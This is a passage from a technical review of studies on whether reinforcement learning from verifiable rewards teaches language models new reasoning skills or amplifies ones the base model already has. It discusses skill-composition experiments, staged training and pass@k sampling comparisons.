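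At first the model slightly prefers moving forward to moving backward, but it also jumps to the other chain fairly often. On a long problem, it will almost certainly jump before it reaches an end, and after a jump it is equally likely to reach either end. Its success rate is therefore about ½, and most groups of responses contain both successes and failures. GRPO would compute many nonzero advantages, but the reward carries almost no information about whether the individual steps were right.

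If every training problem starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, training leaves the model almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n. This holds even though the proof uses exact gradients, without sampling noise. If a fixed share of the problems start within a constant distance of the end, the model learns to move forward reliably in a time proportional to n². It can then follow chains of any length, including longer ones than it saw in training. (The proof assumes that the remaining problems are all long, but in experiments medium-length problems did no harm.)

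Training on short problems helps with long ones because the same weights control every forward move. If training on short chains raises the probability of a correct move from 0.5 to 0.99, the probability of making 100 correct moves in a row rises from 8 × 10⁻³¹ to 37%. The long solution becomes more than 10²⁹ times as likely, even if the model never wrote it during training.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using systems of equations in which some variables depend on others. All the test problems had a complexity of 15 on their scale.

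| Complexity of the training problems | Accuracy on problems of complexity 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model trained on complexities 1 to 10 did far better on the hardest problems than the model trained only on those problems. Easy problems still helped substantially in a further experiment that kept the number of difficulty levels, the share of the hardest problems and the amount of training the same. But training only on very simple problems failed, so the easy problems cannot be too far in difficulty from the hard ones.

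These results confirm that easy problems help, but not that the delay without them is exponential. The theorem proves the exponential delay only for a single-layer linear transformer on the path-following task. It also relies on the model's initial bias toward moving forward. Without a bias of this kind, short problems would have nothing to amplify.

### Selection at each stage or over the whole run

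A defender of selection can accept everything in the ten-step example. At every stage, the model produced the rewarded step one time in ten without anyone showing it a solution, and training only made that step more frequent. Dog breeding counts as selection for the same reason, although no one could have found a dachshund by searching a population of wolves.

Someone who thinks training creates new abilities can accept the same facts. In a million attempts, the base model would have had a one-in-10,000 chance of writing the solution at least once, while the trained model writes it every time. Under Li and Liu's general definition, this would count as capability creation.

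The disagreement is about where to apply the minimum success rate. Suppose the selection claim requires a rate of at least one in 1,000. The example meets this requirement at all ten stages if it applies to the rewarded behaviour at the start of each stage, but falls short by a factor of ten million if it applies to the base model's rate of producing the finished solution.

A limit on each stage is too weak unless the claim also restricts what counts as a stage. Take any base model p₀ and any fine-tuned model q, and define a series of models proportional to

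p₀^(1−t) × q^t,

with t rising from 0 to 1 in equal steps. If the steps are small enough, no response more than doubles its probability from one model to the next. With the probability floor calculated earlier for 100-token responses, 12,000 steps are always enough, even when q has memorized a random serial number. Anyone who may divide a finished run into imaginary stages can therefore describe every possible result as selection at each stage.

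To avoid this, the stages have to be ones the training actually used, each with a reward the model could earn often enough. The claim also needs a limit on how much information those rewards carry. Otherwise, learning the serial number from a checker that marks each digit would count as selection.

The limit on the whole run determines whether sampling the base model could replace the training, while the limit on each stage helps a developer predict whether the training will work before paying for it. For a claim about what the base model "could already produce", the limit on the whole run seems more natural, since the later stages sample from models that are no longer the base model.

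The path-following task is harder for the selection account to explain. A model can learn to follow long chains without ever having produced a correct long response, so training cannot have selected that response at any stage. It can only have selected the forward step on short problems, which the model then repeats on long ones because it uses the same weights for both.

### Where staged training breaks down

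If the checker scores only complete solutions and there are no easier problems to train on, the ten-step example again needs 10¹⁰ samples. The hidden 20-bit code met both conditions.

Partial rewards can also reinforce routes that can't be continued. Suppose half of the model's responses pass the check at stage five, but only one response in 20 passes by a route that can be continued. Plyusov and colleagues derive a formula for how often a group of responses contains both successes and failures but misses the rare correct route. With these numbers, the formula gives 45% of groups of two, 66% of groups of eight and 19% of groups of 32. Updates from these groups reinforce the common route and can make the rare one rarer still. By the time a later stage requires the rare route, the model may have almost stopped using it.

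Training in stages doesn't remove the difficulty of a step whose own probability is negligible. Suppose nine of the ten steps have a probability of 0.1 and the last has 10⁻⁹. Direct search would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Training in stages reduces this to about a billion, nearly all of them for the last step, but that may still be too many to be practical.

All the positive results assume that this does not happen. Bu and colleagues give the base model the basic operations, Rajaraman and colleagues assume that it sometimes solves short blocks, and Ran-Milo and colleagues assume that it tends to move forward. Developers can sometimes divide a rare step into more likely ones or supply a demonstration of it. Practice on other problems may also make the step more likely before it is needed, so its probability in the base model can understate how likely it will be by then.

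A selection claim about steps can therefore be tested. It predicts that if a model almost never takes a necessary step at the start of the stage that rewards that step, a checker's marks will not make the step reliable within a reasonable amount of training. Testing this requires knowing which primitives (single skills that longer solutions use as steps) the model has before training. In controlled experiments on composing known skills, researchers can choose those primitives themselves.

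## Controlled experiments on composing known skills

When a model trained on real mathematics problems writes an unfamiliar solution, its pre-training text may have contained something similar, and nobody can be sure it didn't. Synthetic tasks remove much of this uncertainty. Researchers invent a few skills, teach them to a model separately and hold out certain combinations for the test, so they know which skills the model has practised and which combinations it has never seen. A program can check every answer.

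Problems that combine known skills also help distinguish selection among whole responses from selection among steps, because only selection among whole responses requires the starting model to solve such problems occasionally.

### Nested string functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 short functions that change a string of letters, for instance by removing its vowels or reversing it, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through ordinary post-training. In the first stage, the model saw the code of one function at a time and worked out the function's output for a given string. They kept the correct responses, deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the resulting 116,000 or so examples, so the model had to learn what each name stood for.

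In the second stage, the model saw only the functions' names and received a reward when its final string was right. Some runs used single functions, and others used pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)). The test problems combined functions from a separate group, so none of these combinations had appeared in training. For comparison, Yuan and colleagues tried rejection fine-tuning, which repeatedly collects the model's correct responses and trains the model to imitate them.

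| Second-stage training | Accuracy with two functions | Accuracy with three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | 2.6% at most |

In the reinforcement-learning runs that included pairs, accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on three-function problems and from 1% to 15% on four-function problems. Training included neither kind of problem, so it cannot have selected correct responses to them. As in the path-following task, practice on short problems changed weights that the model also uses on longer ones.

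Yuan and colleagues then gave the models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. On problems with one or two functions, extra attempts narrowed the gap between the starting model and the trained one. On problems with five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. If training had only selected whole responses that the starting model could already produce within that many attempts, the lead should have shrunk on the five-function problems too. Yuan and colleagues suspect that earlier pass@k comparisons showed converging curves partly because the base models could already solve most of the test problems.

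The starting model's occasional successes may also overstate its ability to combine functions. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, which leaves a word like "planet" unchanged, so a response that skips this function can still be right. Yuan and colleagues had another language model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, classify the responses to three-function problems. More than half of the starting model's responses ignored the nesting, and over 35% misread it. After reinforcement learning on pairs, no response ignored the nesting, and the most common error was carrying out one of the functions incorrectly.

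This is good evidence that the model's approach changed, but some of the gain could be the recovery of a habit that the first training stage had weakened. Llama had certainly seen nested function calls in ordinary code. The first stage then trained it on more than 100,000 correct responses to single-function problems, which may have taught it to expect only one function. Testing the original model on nested problems with the code supplied would help show how much of the gain was recovery.

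### Practice on single skills often isn't enough

Training on single functions hardly improved performance on longer combinations, and other researchers have found the same pattern. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks involving data structures, which are ways for a program to store information. An atomic task requires one operation, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of the array [1, 2, 3]. A compound task adds more operations, such as then deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, and the model has to give only the final array, [2, 5, 4, 3].

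One copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on atomic tasks and another on compound tasks, for the same number of steps. The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the test problems went up to 30. Atomic training helped slightly when a compound task repeated one kind of operation. It helped little or not at all when the task mixed insertions and deletions, and the same was true of two other models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On a task that required working out several branches and merging the results, all versions were nearly perfect at the single operations, but the accuracy of the version with atomic training soon fell to almost zero as the problems grew. Compound training improved results on compound tasks and generally preserved or improved results on atomic ones.

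The comparison slightly favours compound training, because each compound problem gives practice in several operations. But extra practice can't explain the failure on the branching task, where the model already performed the single operations almost perfectly.

He and colleagues explain the difference with a bound. Let ε be the model's error rate on atomic tasks, and suppose that a compound task has T steps. Then

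probability of failure ≤ C_T × ε,

where C_T measures how much more often situations arise in compound solutions than in atomic training. It is at least T if the model can reach every step without an error. With ε = 1% and 30 steps, the bound is therefore at least 30%. If compound solutions often lead to situations that are ten times rarer in atomic training, C_T can reach 300 and the bound guarantees nothing. Branching tasks can also offer several valid next steps at once, which never happens in an atomic task, so even perfect atomic accuracy doesn't limit errors there.

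Measuring a primitive in isolation can therefore give the wrong probability for a selection claim about steps. A model that inserts an item correctly 99% of the time when that is its only task may do much worse after eight other operations.

*OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar problem in mathematics. Reinforcement learning on two separate skills often raised accuracy on each above 69%, but the models almost always failed on problems that required both. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a different result in coding. After training, models combined programming skills, which they had almost never done before. The paper's explanation is that a model can combine programs by merging their parts, whereas the mathematics problems required new reasoning steps.

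If practice on combinations is what helps, developers can make more of it from problems they already have. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this with ordinary mathematics problems in *Composition-RL*. About 75% of their training problems soon became so easy that every response in a group was correct and GRPO could learn nothing more from them, so they chained problems together. In one example, the first problem asks for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, which is 7. In the second, the number 1 is replaced by an unknown Y that is "6 less than" the first answer.

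A 4-billion-parameter model trained on 12,000 such pairs averaged 30.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 28.1% after training on the original problems. The average was 24.8% when the two problems in each pair were not linked, and 28.0% when they were linked but the first answer was supplied. The benefit evidently came from having to work out the first answer and use it. Training on pairs also raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40.3% to 69.4%.

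The largest model (30 billion parameters) gained 10.5 points on the benchmarks after training on the full set of pairs. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the method improves with scale. But after ordinary training this model scored only 29.2%, well below the 37.5% of a 14-billion-parameter model, so part of the gain may reflect a poor baseline. The study also provides little evidence about whole-response selection, because models with ordinary training already solved at least 40% of the three-problem chains.

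### What happens when a primitive is missing

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model needs to have each skill separately before reinforcement learning can combine them. They invented biographies linked by 39 relations, such as spouse and business partner. One skill was recalling facts from training, and the other was reading new facts in the prompt. A combined question might ask for the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's chief editor. The prompt names the editor, and the model has to recall the rest.

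They first trained copies of Qwen-2.5-1.5B with supervised fine-tuning, either on the two skills separately or directly on combined questions.

| Supervised training | Familiar chains of relations | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with a relation absent from training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two skills separately | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| Combined questions | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |

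Reinforcement learning on 12,800 combined questions then nearly doubled the accuracy of the model that had learned both skills separately, including on the third kind of question. Models that had learned only one skill did not generalize well after the same training. Neither did models that had seen only a small share of the combined questions, although they started with about the same accuracy as the model with both skills. Whether a model had learned both skills separately therefore predicted its later improvement better than its initial accuracy on the combined questions did.

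Cheng and colleagues also sampled up to 512 responses per question. The gain from reinforcement learning persisted at 512 attempts when the model had started with both skills, but had nearly vanished by 32 when it had started from combined questions. They conclude that reinforcement learning creates new skills in the first case and only amplifies existing ones in the second.

The evidence for creation is weaker than this suggests, because the model with both skills could already combine them sometimes, answering between a quarter and a third of the combined questions correctly. Even on the questions it kept missing, 512 failures only make success rates above about 0.6% implausible.

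Yuan and colleagues also found that practice in combining string functions helped models combine arithmetic operations in the puzzle Countdown, but only if the models had already learned the puzzle's basics. They first taught some models these basics with supervised fine-tuning, then used reinforcement learning only on string problems. On Countdown problems with three numbers, accuracy was about 17% before the string training, 20% after training on single functions and 35% after training that included pairs of functions. A model that had practised pairs but had not learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

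### Learning from failures as well as successes

Li and Liu proposed supervised fine-tuning on responses that had passed a check as a fair baseline for reinforcement learning. Rejection fine-tuning does this, and it did far worse than reinforcement learning in the string experiment. If reinforcement learning merely copied the model's whole successful responses, we would expect the two methods to give similar results.

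*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* bases its explanation on a task in which a program can check every step. The researchers trained a small transformer from scratch on an invented grammar, so no unknown pre-training text could affect the result. Each rule replaces a short string with a single symbol, such as "dff" with "b", or does the reverse. They pre-trained the model on chains of these replacements, one rule at a time, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to a particular symbol within 256 tokens.

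On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time makes the solution too long to fit, so the model has to take shortcuts. For example, it can replace "bae" directly with "a" because "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a". With 1,024 attempts per problem, the starting model solved one in 16 problems at the third of five difficulty levels and none of the 32 problems at the two highest levels. A success rate of one in a thousand on each of those 32 would have produced about 33 successes on average. After reinforcement learning on only the three lower levels, the model could solve hard problems within 16 attempts.

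Valid shortcuts became common only after about 5,000 training iterations. By about 12,500, they were more common than single-rule steps, and most later shortcuts repeated ones the model had already found. Rejection fine-tuning also led the model to try many shortcuts, but most were invalid.

The difference comes from how the methods treat failed responses. Suppose that n of the G responses in a GRPO group are correct. Let k⁺ be the number of correct responses that contain a certain shortcut, and k⁻ the number of incorrect ones that contain it. The total advantage of the responses with the shortcut is then proportional to

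k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n).

In a group of 16 responses with four successes, an invalid shortcut might appear in two of the successes and nine of the 12 failures. Its frequency among successes minus its frequency among failures is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to imitate the successes, including the shortcut in half of them.

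GRPO can select parts of responses by comparing successes with failures, even though the checker grades only whole responses. This supports the claim that fine-tuning selects individual steps. But the model kept finding new shortcuts throughout training, most often around iteration 10,000, so many first appeared only after thousands of updates. Supporting the claim that the base model "could already produce" these shortcuts would require measuring how often it did so before training.

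The result also held to some extent in a real language model. After learning to simplify Boolean circuits, Qwen3-4B found solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before training. Its shortcuts also worked with new variables and with one kind of simplification that training had never required.

### When no success appears before training

Qu tries to predict such outcomes from two measurements of the starting model. Full-solution support is how often the model solves the whole problem within a practical number of samples. Primitive coverage is its lowest success rate on any primitive when each is tested separately.

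If a model scores high on both the separate tests of primitives and full solutions, it is in the amplification regime, and training should mainly make its existing successes more frequent. If it has the primitives but almost never completes a solution, it is composition-limited. If it almost never completes a solution and also lacks a primitive, it is acquisition-limited and probably needs other training first. If it completes solutions but fails the separate tests, the tests may be wrong or the model may be using a shortcut.

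Qu tested these ideas with two operations on strings of five digits. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and operation G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the result. Each problem required two to four operations, with at least one of each kind. A program checked every intermediate string as well as the answer, so a correct answer with wrong steps got no credit. Qu trained three small models on different mixtures of single operations and combined examples, then ran the same reinforcement learning three times on each. The table compares average pass@1 on 150 held-out problems before and after reinforcement learning.

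| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F only, then 100 combined examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F only, then 300 combined examples | 0.003 → 0.172 | 0.001 → 0.234 | 0.005 → 0.399 |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0.476 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 0.064 → 0.452 | 0.548 → 0.979 | 0.046 → 0.311 |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 0.751 → 0.988 | 0.960 → 0.989 | 0.192 → 0.868 |

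The models that had learned F and G separately were nearly perfect at both, but none solved any held-out problem in 64 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, two of the three models stayed at zero and Gemma rose to 0.476.

Qu found in the training logs that, before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Training therefore had a few complete successes to reinforce, and the shared weights could carry the improvement to other problems. Without the logs, Gemma's result seems to refute any selection claim with a sampling budget, since training appears to have produced a reliable behaviour that never occurred before.

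If Gemma solved each of the six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000. If six in 2,000 held-out problems were also solvable, a set of 150 would contain no solvable problems 64% of the time. The observed pass@64 of zero was therefore the most likely result even if the held-out problems were no harder than the training ones. A pass@k of zero on a small test set doesn't rule out successes during training, because training may use many more problems.

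The logs support the claim that reinforcement learning from final marks needs at least some complete successes among the model's own samples. They do not support the stronger claim that the base model must solve a problem at least once in 1,000 attempts if the trained model usually solves it. After training, pass@64 was 0.500, hardly above pass@1, so Gemma solved about 75 of the 150 problems almost every time. If the base model had solved each of those 75 at a rate of one in 1,000, the 4,800 attempts on them before training would have produced about five successes, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 0.8%.

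Because Qu looked at the logs only after the surprising result, the explanation needs a separate test. One could remove the six problems, and any others that Gemma solves with further sampling, and repeat the training. If the budgeted claim is right, Gemma should then stay at zero. Repeating the original run many times would also help, because one or two of the three runs that averaged 0.476 could have had no successes during training.

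The same reasoning may explain a conflict between earlier studies. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model had to solve a chain of small algebra problems, using each answer in the next problem. Reinforcement learning greatly improved its performance on chains of three to five problems if supervised training had included some two-problem examples. Without those examples, reinforcement learning did not help, even though the model could solve the separate problems. The paper notes the conflict with the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned to combine functions without any demonstrations. But their model solved about 5% of three-function problems at the start, so reinforcement learning had successes to reinforce.

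Qu accepts that the experiments do not establish that primitive coverage predicts anything beyond full-solution support. They do suggest that demonstrations are more useful to models that already have the primitives. A hundred combined examples gave the models with both operations some initial success but did not help those that had learned only F. The separate tests of each operation could also mislead, because the models that learned G only from 300 combined examples almost always failed when asked to perform G alone, yet used it correctly in some complete solutions.

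### Selection among steps

These experiments refute the claim that training selects only whole responses that the starting model produces within about a thousand attempts. They fit the claim that training selects among steps much better. When Qu's models had no training in G, reinforcement learning achieved nothing. String training could not make up for missing Countdown skills, and the data-structure models improved only modestly on tasks that required unfamiliar skills. *RL Grokking Recipe* likewise reports almost no success on problems that needed a qualitatively different kind of solution. These results don't prove that rewarding final answers can never teach a new primitive, but the claim about steps predicts them, and opposite results would have counted against it.

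*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* defends a similar view. It models a chain of reasoning as a series of choices among reusable parts, and attributes the gains from reinforcement learning on unfamiliar problems to new combinations of those parts. On this view, training that works entirely by selection can still build a procedure that the base model never used.

Whether that is true can depend on what counts as a step, as another Countdown experiment shows. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) sorted solutions by the form of their arithmetic, so that 9/3 + 1, for example, has the form A/B + C. They removed every training problem built on this form, including its extensions to four numbers, and trained a model with reinforcement learning on the rest. The model still learned to use the missing forms.

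Before training, the base model could write all of these forms, but it could hardly ever write one for a puzzle that required it, even with 512 times as many samples as training used. If writing an expression of the form A/B + C counts as a step, the base model already had that step, but it had barely any ability, or none, to recognize when the form would reach the target. Someone who defends selection among steps would have to choose which of these abilities counts as the step before the experiment.

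The order of the steps also matters. Expressions with four numbers always use three operations, but after training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 88% of the time when it divided one pair by another and only 61% of the time when it divided a single number by an expression of three. In the second case, the model has to write the division sign before it has worked out what comes after it. Multiplying the probabilities of the separate operations would miss this difference. A model trained by supervised fine-tuning learned the types of expression in a different order, so the difficulty doesn't come from the puzzles alone.

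Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and many of the models had already had some post-training. Larger base models may combine skills often enough that reinforcement learning only has to amplify the results, or they may have other ways to reach a solution when one primitive is missing. The tasks also divide into separate skills unusually clearly. A problem in Qu's study consists of F and G in a stated order, whereas two mathematicians could divide the same proof into different steps and disagree about which steps a model already knew. For ordinary reasoning problems, researchers have therefore mostly counted how often the base model reaches the right answer.

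## Sampling tests on trained reasoning models

Yue and colleagues made the best-known of these counts. For mathematics, they compared the base models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. They drew up to 1,024 responses per problem on six problem sets, ranging from school arithmetic to AIME 2024. For programming and questions about images, the starting models had already had some post-training.

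The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models usually caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then moved ahead. On Minerva, one of the mathematics test sets, the largest base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
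|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training made the model much more reliable, but it solved fewer problems within 256 attempts than the base model did, even among the problems it had trained on. Reduced variety in its answers explains only part of this drop. When Yue and colleagues made a trained model's output as random as the base model's, it solved slightly more problems given many attempts, but still fewer than the base model.

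The base model does not always score higher, though. On MATH500, Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, and all six trained models had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model (96.4% to 97.4%, compared with 96.2%). The trained models solved one to six more questions.

They also listed which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven. In a batch of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

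Selection explains why the base model's pass@k catches up with the trained model's as k grows, but not why it ends up higher. Wu and colleagues prove that exact reweighting by a right-or-wrong reward never lowers the success rate on any problem, so it cannot lower pass@k either. The trained model's losses must therefore come from differences between real training and exact reweighting. One likely cause is that the model uses the same weights for every problem, so reinforcing an approach that works on some problems can make it worse at others.

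### How likely the base model is to write the trained model's responses

Two models can solve the same problem by different methods. Yue and colleagues therefore measured how well the base model predicts the trained model's responses, using perplexity. For a response of T tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ).

A perplexity of 1 means that the model predicted every token with certainty, and a perplexity of 2 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave the tokens was ½. For two AIME problems, Yue and colleagues measured the base model's perplexity on 16 responses from the base model and 16 from the trained model. The perplexities of the trained model's responses were in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses. They conclude that the base model is highly likely to generate such responses.

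A sample of two problems is small, and an average over tokens can hide a decisive step that the base model would rarely take. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95. Its perplexity is 1.053. If one token has a probability of one in a million instead, the perplexity rises only to 1.067, but the base model would write that response far less often.

Trained and base models seem to differ mainly at a small share of tokens. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used 120 AIME problems to compare Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by reinforcement learning. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the responses, but substituted the trained model's most probable token wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised the base model's pass@1 to 18.4%.

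At those positions, the trained model's choice need not be rare for the base model. But a typical response of about 6,200 tokens contains about 250 such positions. If the base model made each choice with probability 0.3, it would make all 250 with a probability of about 10⁻¹³¹. Most of the substitutions in the successful responses that Zhang and colleagues examined were ordinary changes of wording, so many other sequences would presumably work too. Testing a selection claim requires the total probability of all the sequences that would work, which nobody knows.

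With 256 attempts, this combination of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.6% for the base model and 61.4% for the trained one. Its lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model might be due to chance. The trained model's choices can therefore be useful even on problems it rarely solves by itself. Zhang and colleagues don't take this as proof that training created new reasoning paths.

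Yue and colleagues got a different result with distillation. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat its base model at every k. Wu and colleagues made a closer comparison by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problem collection with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. With 256 attempts at each of 675 olympiad problems, supervised fine-tuning gained 49 problems relative to the base model and lost 25, whereas reinforcement learning gained 25 and lost 61. This fits an account in which worked solutions supply methods that a checker's marks do not.

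### Questions kept, gained and lost

Overall scores can hide changes in which problems a model solves. Wu and colleagues call a question accessible if a model's success rate on it exceeds a threshold ε under a stated decoding method. They can't observe that rate directly, so they count a question as part of a model's "empirical support" when at least one of n responses passes the checker. Empirical support is a simpler version of accessible support, with a budget for sampling only.

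Most of their comparisons used 4,096 or 8,192 responses per mathematics question and 1,024 or 2,048 for other subjects. The row for OLMo-2-1B covers mathematics only, with 256 responses.

| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B (version 2) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
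| AceReason-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Chance accounts for some of the gains and losses. If both models have a success rate of exactly 1/n on a question, each finds a solution in n samples 63% of the time, so the question counts as gained 23% of the time and as lost 23% of the time. Such questions should produce similar numbers of gains and losses. ProRL's 175 losses against 48 gains are far too lopsided to be chance alone, but chance could easily explain the 23 and 16 for Phi4-Reason-Plus.

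The starting models also limit what we can infer about base models from these counts. ProRL, for example, started from a small model that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The table shows that reinforcement learning added few questions to those this distilled model could solve, but it doesn't show that the original base model could solve the same questions. Some starting models were also so strong that they had few more questions to learn to solve. AceReason-7B's starting model already solved all 30 AIME 2025 problems within 8,192 attempts.

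ProRL is the main counterexample from ordinary reinforcement learning. It reports tasks on which the starting model failed in every sample, while the trained model succeeded every time. Wu and colleagues retested the models on puzzles from the same collection, with more attempts.

| Task | Starting model, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Largest number of attempts | Starting model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
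| Probabilities of dice rolls | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Colouring a graph with 20 points | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Moving boxes on a grid | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Counting legs | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

On the dice and graph tasks, the starting model seemed incapable mostly because it was sampled too few times. On the box task, ProRL still led at 16,384 attempts. This task is the best candidate here for a real extension of the starting model's abilities, although the starting model was still improving when the test ended.

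Part of ProRL's original advantage may have come from answer formatting. ProRL had trained on problems from this collection, so it generally wrote its answers in the form the checker accepted. The starting model often used other forms, such as a different notation for fractions or extra markup around the answer. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and adjusted the answer processing before comparing the models. Without these corrections, a model that had learned only the format would seem to have learned to solve the problems.

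### Right answers with wrong reasoning

At large k, a model can also reach a right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 64% chance of solving a given problem at least once in 1,024 attempts, and a 99.97% chance in 8,192.

In Wu and colleagues' test on AIME 2024, the starting model solved 93.3% of the problems within 8,192 attempts and ProRL solved 83.3%. Uniform random guessing would almost certainly have solved all 30 problems in that many attempts, so these scores alone are poor evidence of reasoning. But neither model can have been guessing uniformly, since both missed some problems.

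Yue and colleagues took precautions against lucky guesses. They read the base model's successful responses to 25 GSM8K questions that it got right less than 5% of the time, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. They also removed AIME problems that the model could occasionally answer without any reasoning. They could judge six of the hardest remaining problems that the base model solved, and five had at least one valid solution. Programming tests are much harder to pass by luck, and the base model caught up on those too.

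*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which counts a response only if both its final answer and its chain of reasoning are correct. The paper compares Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. The trained model scored higher on this measure at every number of attempts, K, up to 1,024.

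Wen and colleagues used a smaller language model to judge the reasoning and checked its reliability by hand. Small error rates matter when K is large. If the judge wrongly approves 1% of flawed solutions and a model reaches the right answer by flawed reasoning 100 times, there is a 63% chance that at least one of those responses will pass. They also require the reasoning to be complete. A base model can therefore fail by skipping steps even when its method is right, so some of the trained model's lead may come from clearer explanations.

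Their theorem explains how rewards for final answers can improve reasoning. Let c be the share of responses with correct reasoning, and suppose that correct reasoning leads to the right answer with probability a and flawed reasoning with a smaller probability b. In a large GRPO group, the average advantages are

correct reasoning: (1 − c)(a − b)/σ

flawed reasoning: −c(a − b)/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With c = 0.2, a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, these are 0.97 and −0.24. Training therefore makes correct reasoning more common, even though the checker never examines it.

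This is a selection mechanism, because it works only if some of the model's own responses contain correct reasoning. Wen and colleagues' results count against the view that training improves only the answers, but they do not refute the view that training selects among lines of reasoning the base model sometimes produces.

### Training that solves more problems

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, propose that the order of training matters. They trained a language model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved at various points during pre-training. Reinforcement learning expanded the range of the model's output when applied directly to these copies, and narrowed it only after supervised fine-tuning.

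This fits some of the losses Wu and colleagues reported, since ProRL started from a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. It fits Yue and colleagues' results less well, because in their mathematics comparisons they applied reinforcement learning directly to base models and still found narrowing. The pre-training data may explain the difference. A base model trained on many worked solutions may behave as if it had already been through some supervised fine-tuning, but testing this would require control over the pre-training text.

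Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report a larger gain. They sample each training problem up to 256 times to find the limit of the student model's abilities. A stronger model then writes solutions to 10 problems that the student rarely solves and 10 that are slightly too hard for it. After a little supervised fine-tuning on these solutions, they continue training with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeat this cycle three times.

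Averaged over five starting models and three sets of mathematics problems, pass@256 ended 9.8 percentage points above the starting models' score, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

The teacher's solutions supply outside information, and far more per problem than a checker's marks do. A 1,000-token solution with a perplexity of 1.5 under the student carries about 585 bits, although most of that is wording. Cai and colleagues say that problems beyond the student's reach need external structure before rewards can help. Their result is therefore compatible with the claim by Yue and colleagues, which covers only reinforcement learning from a checker's marks.

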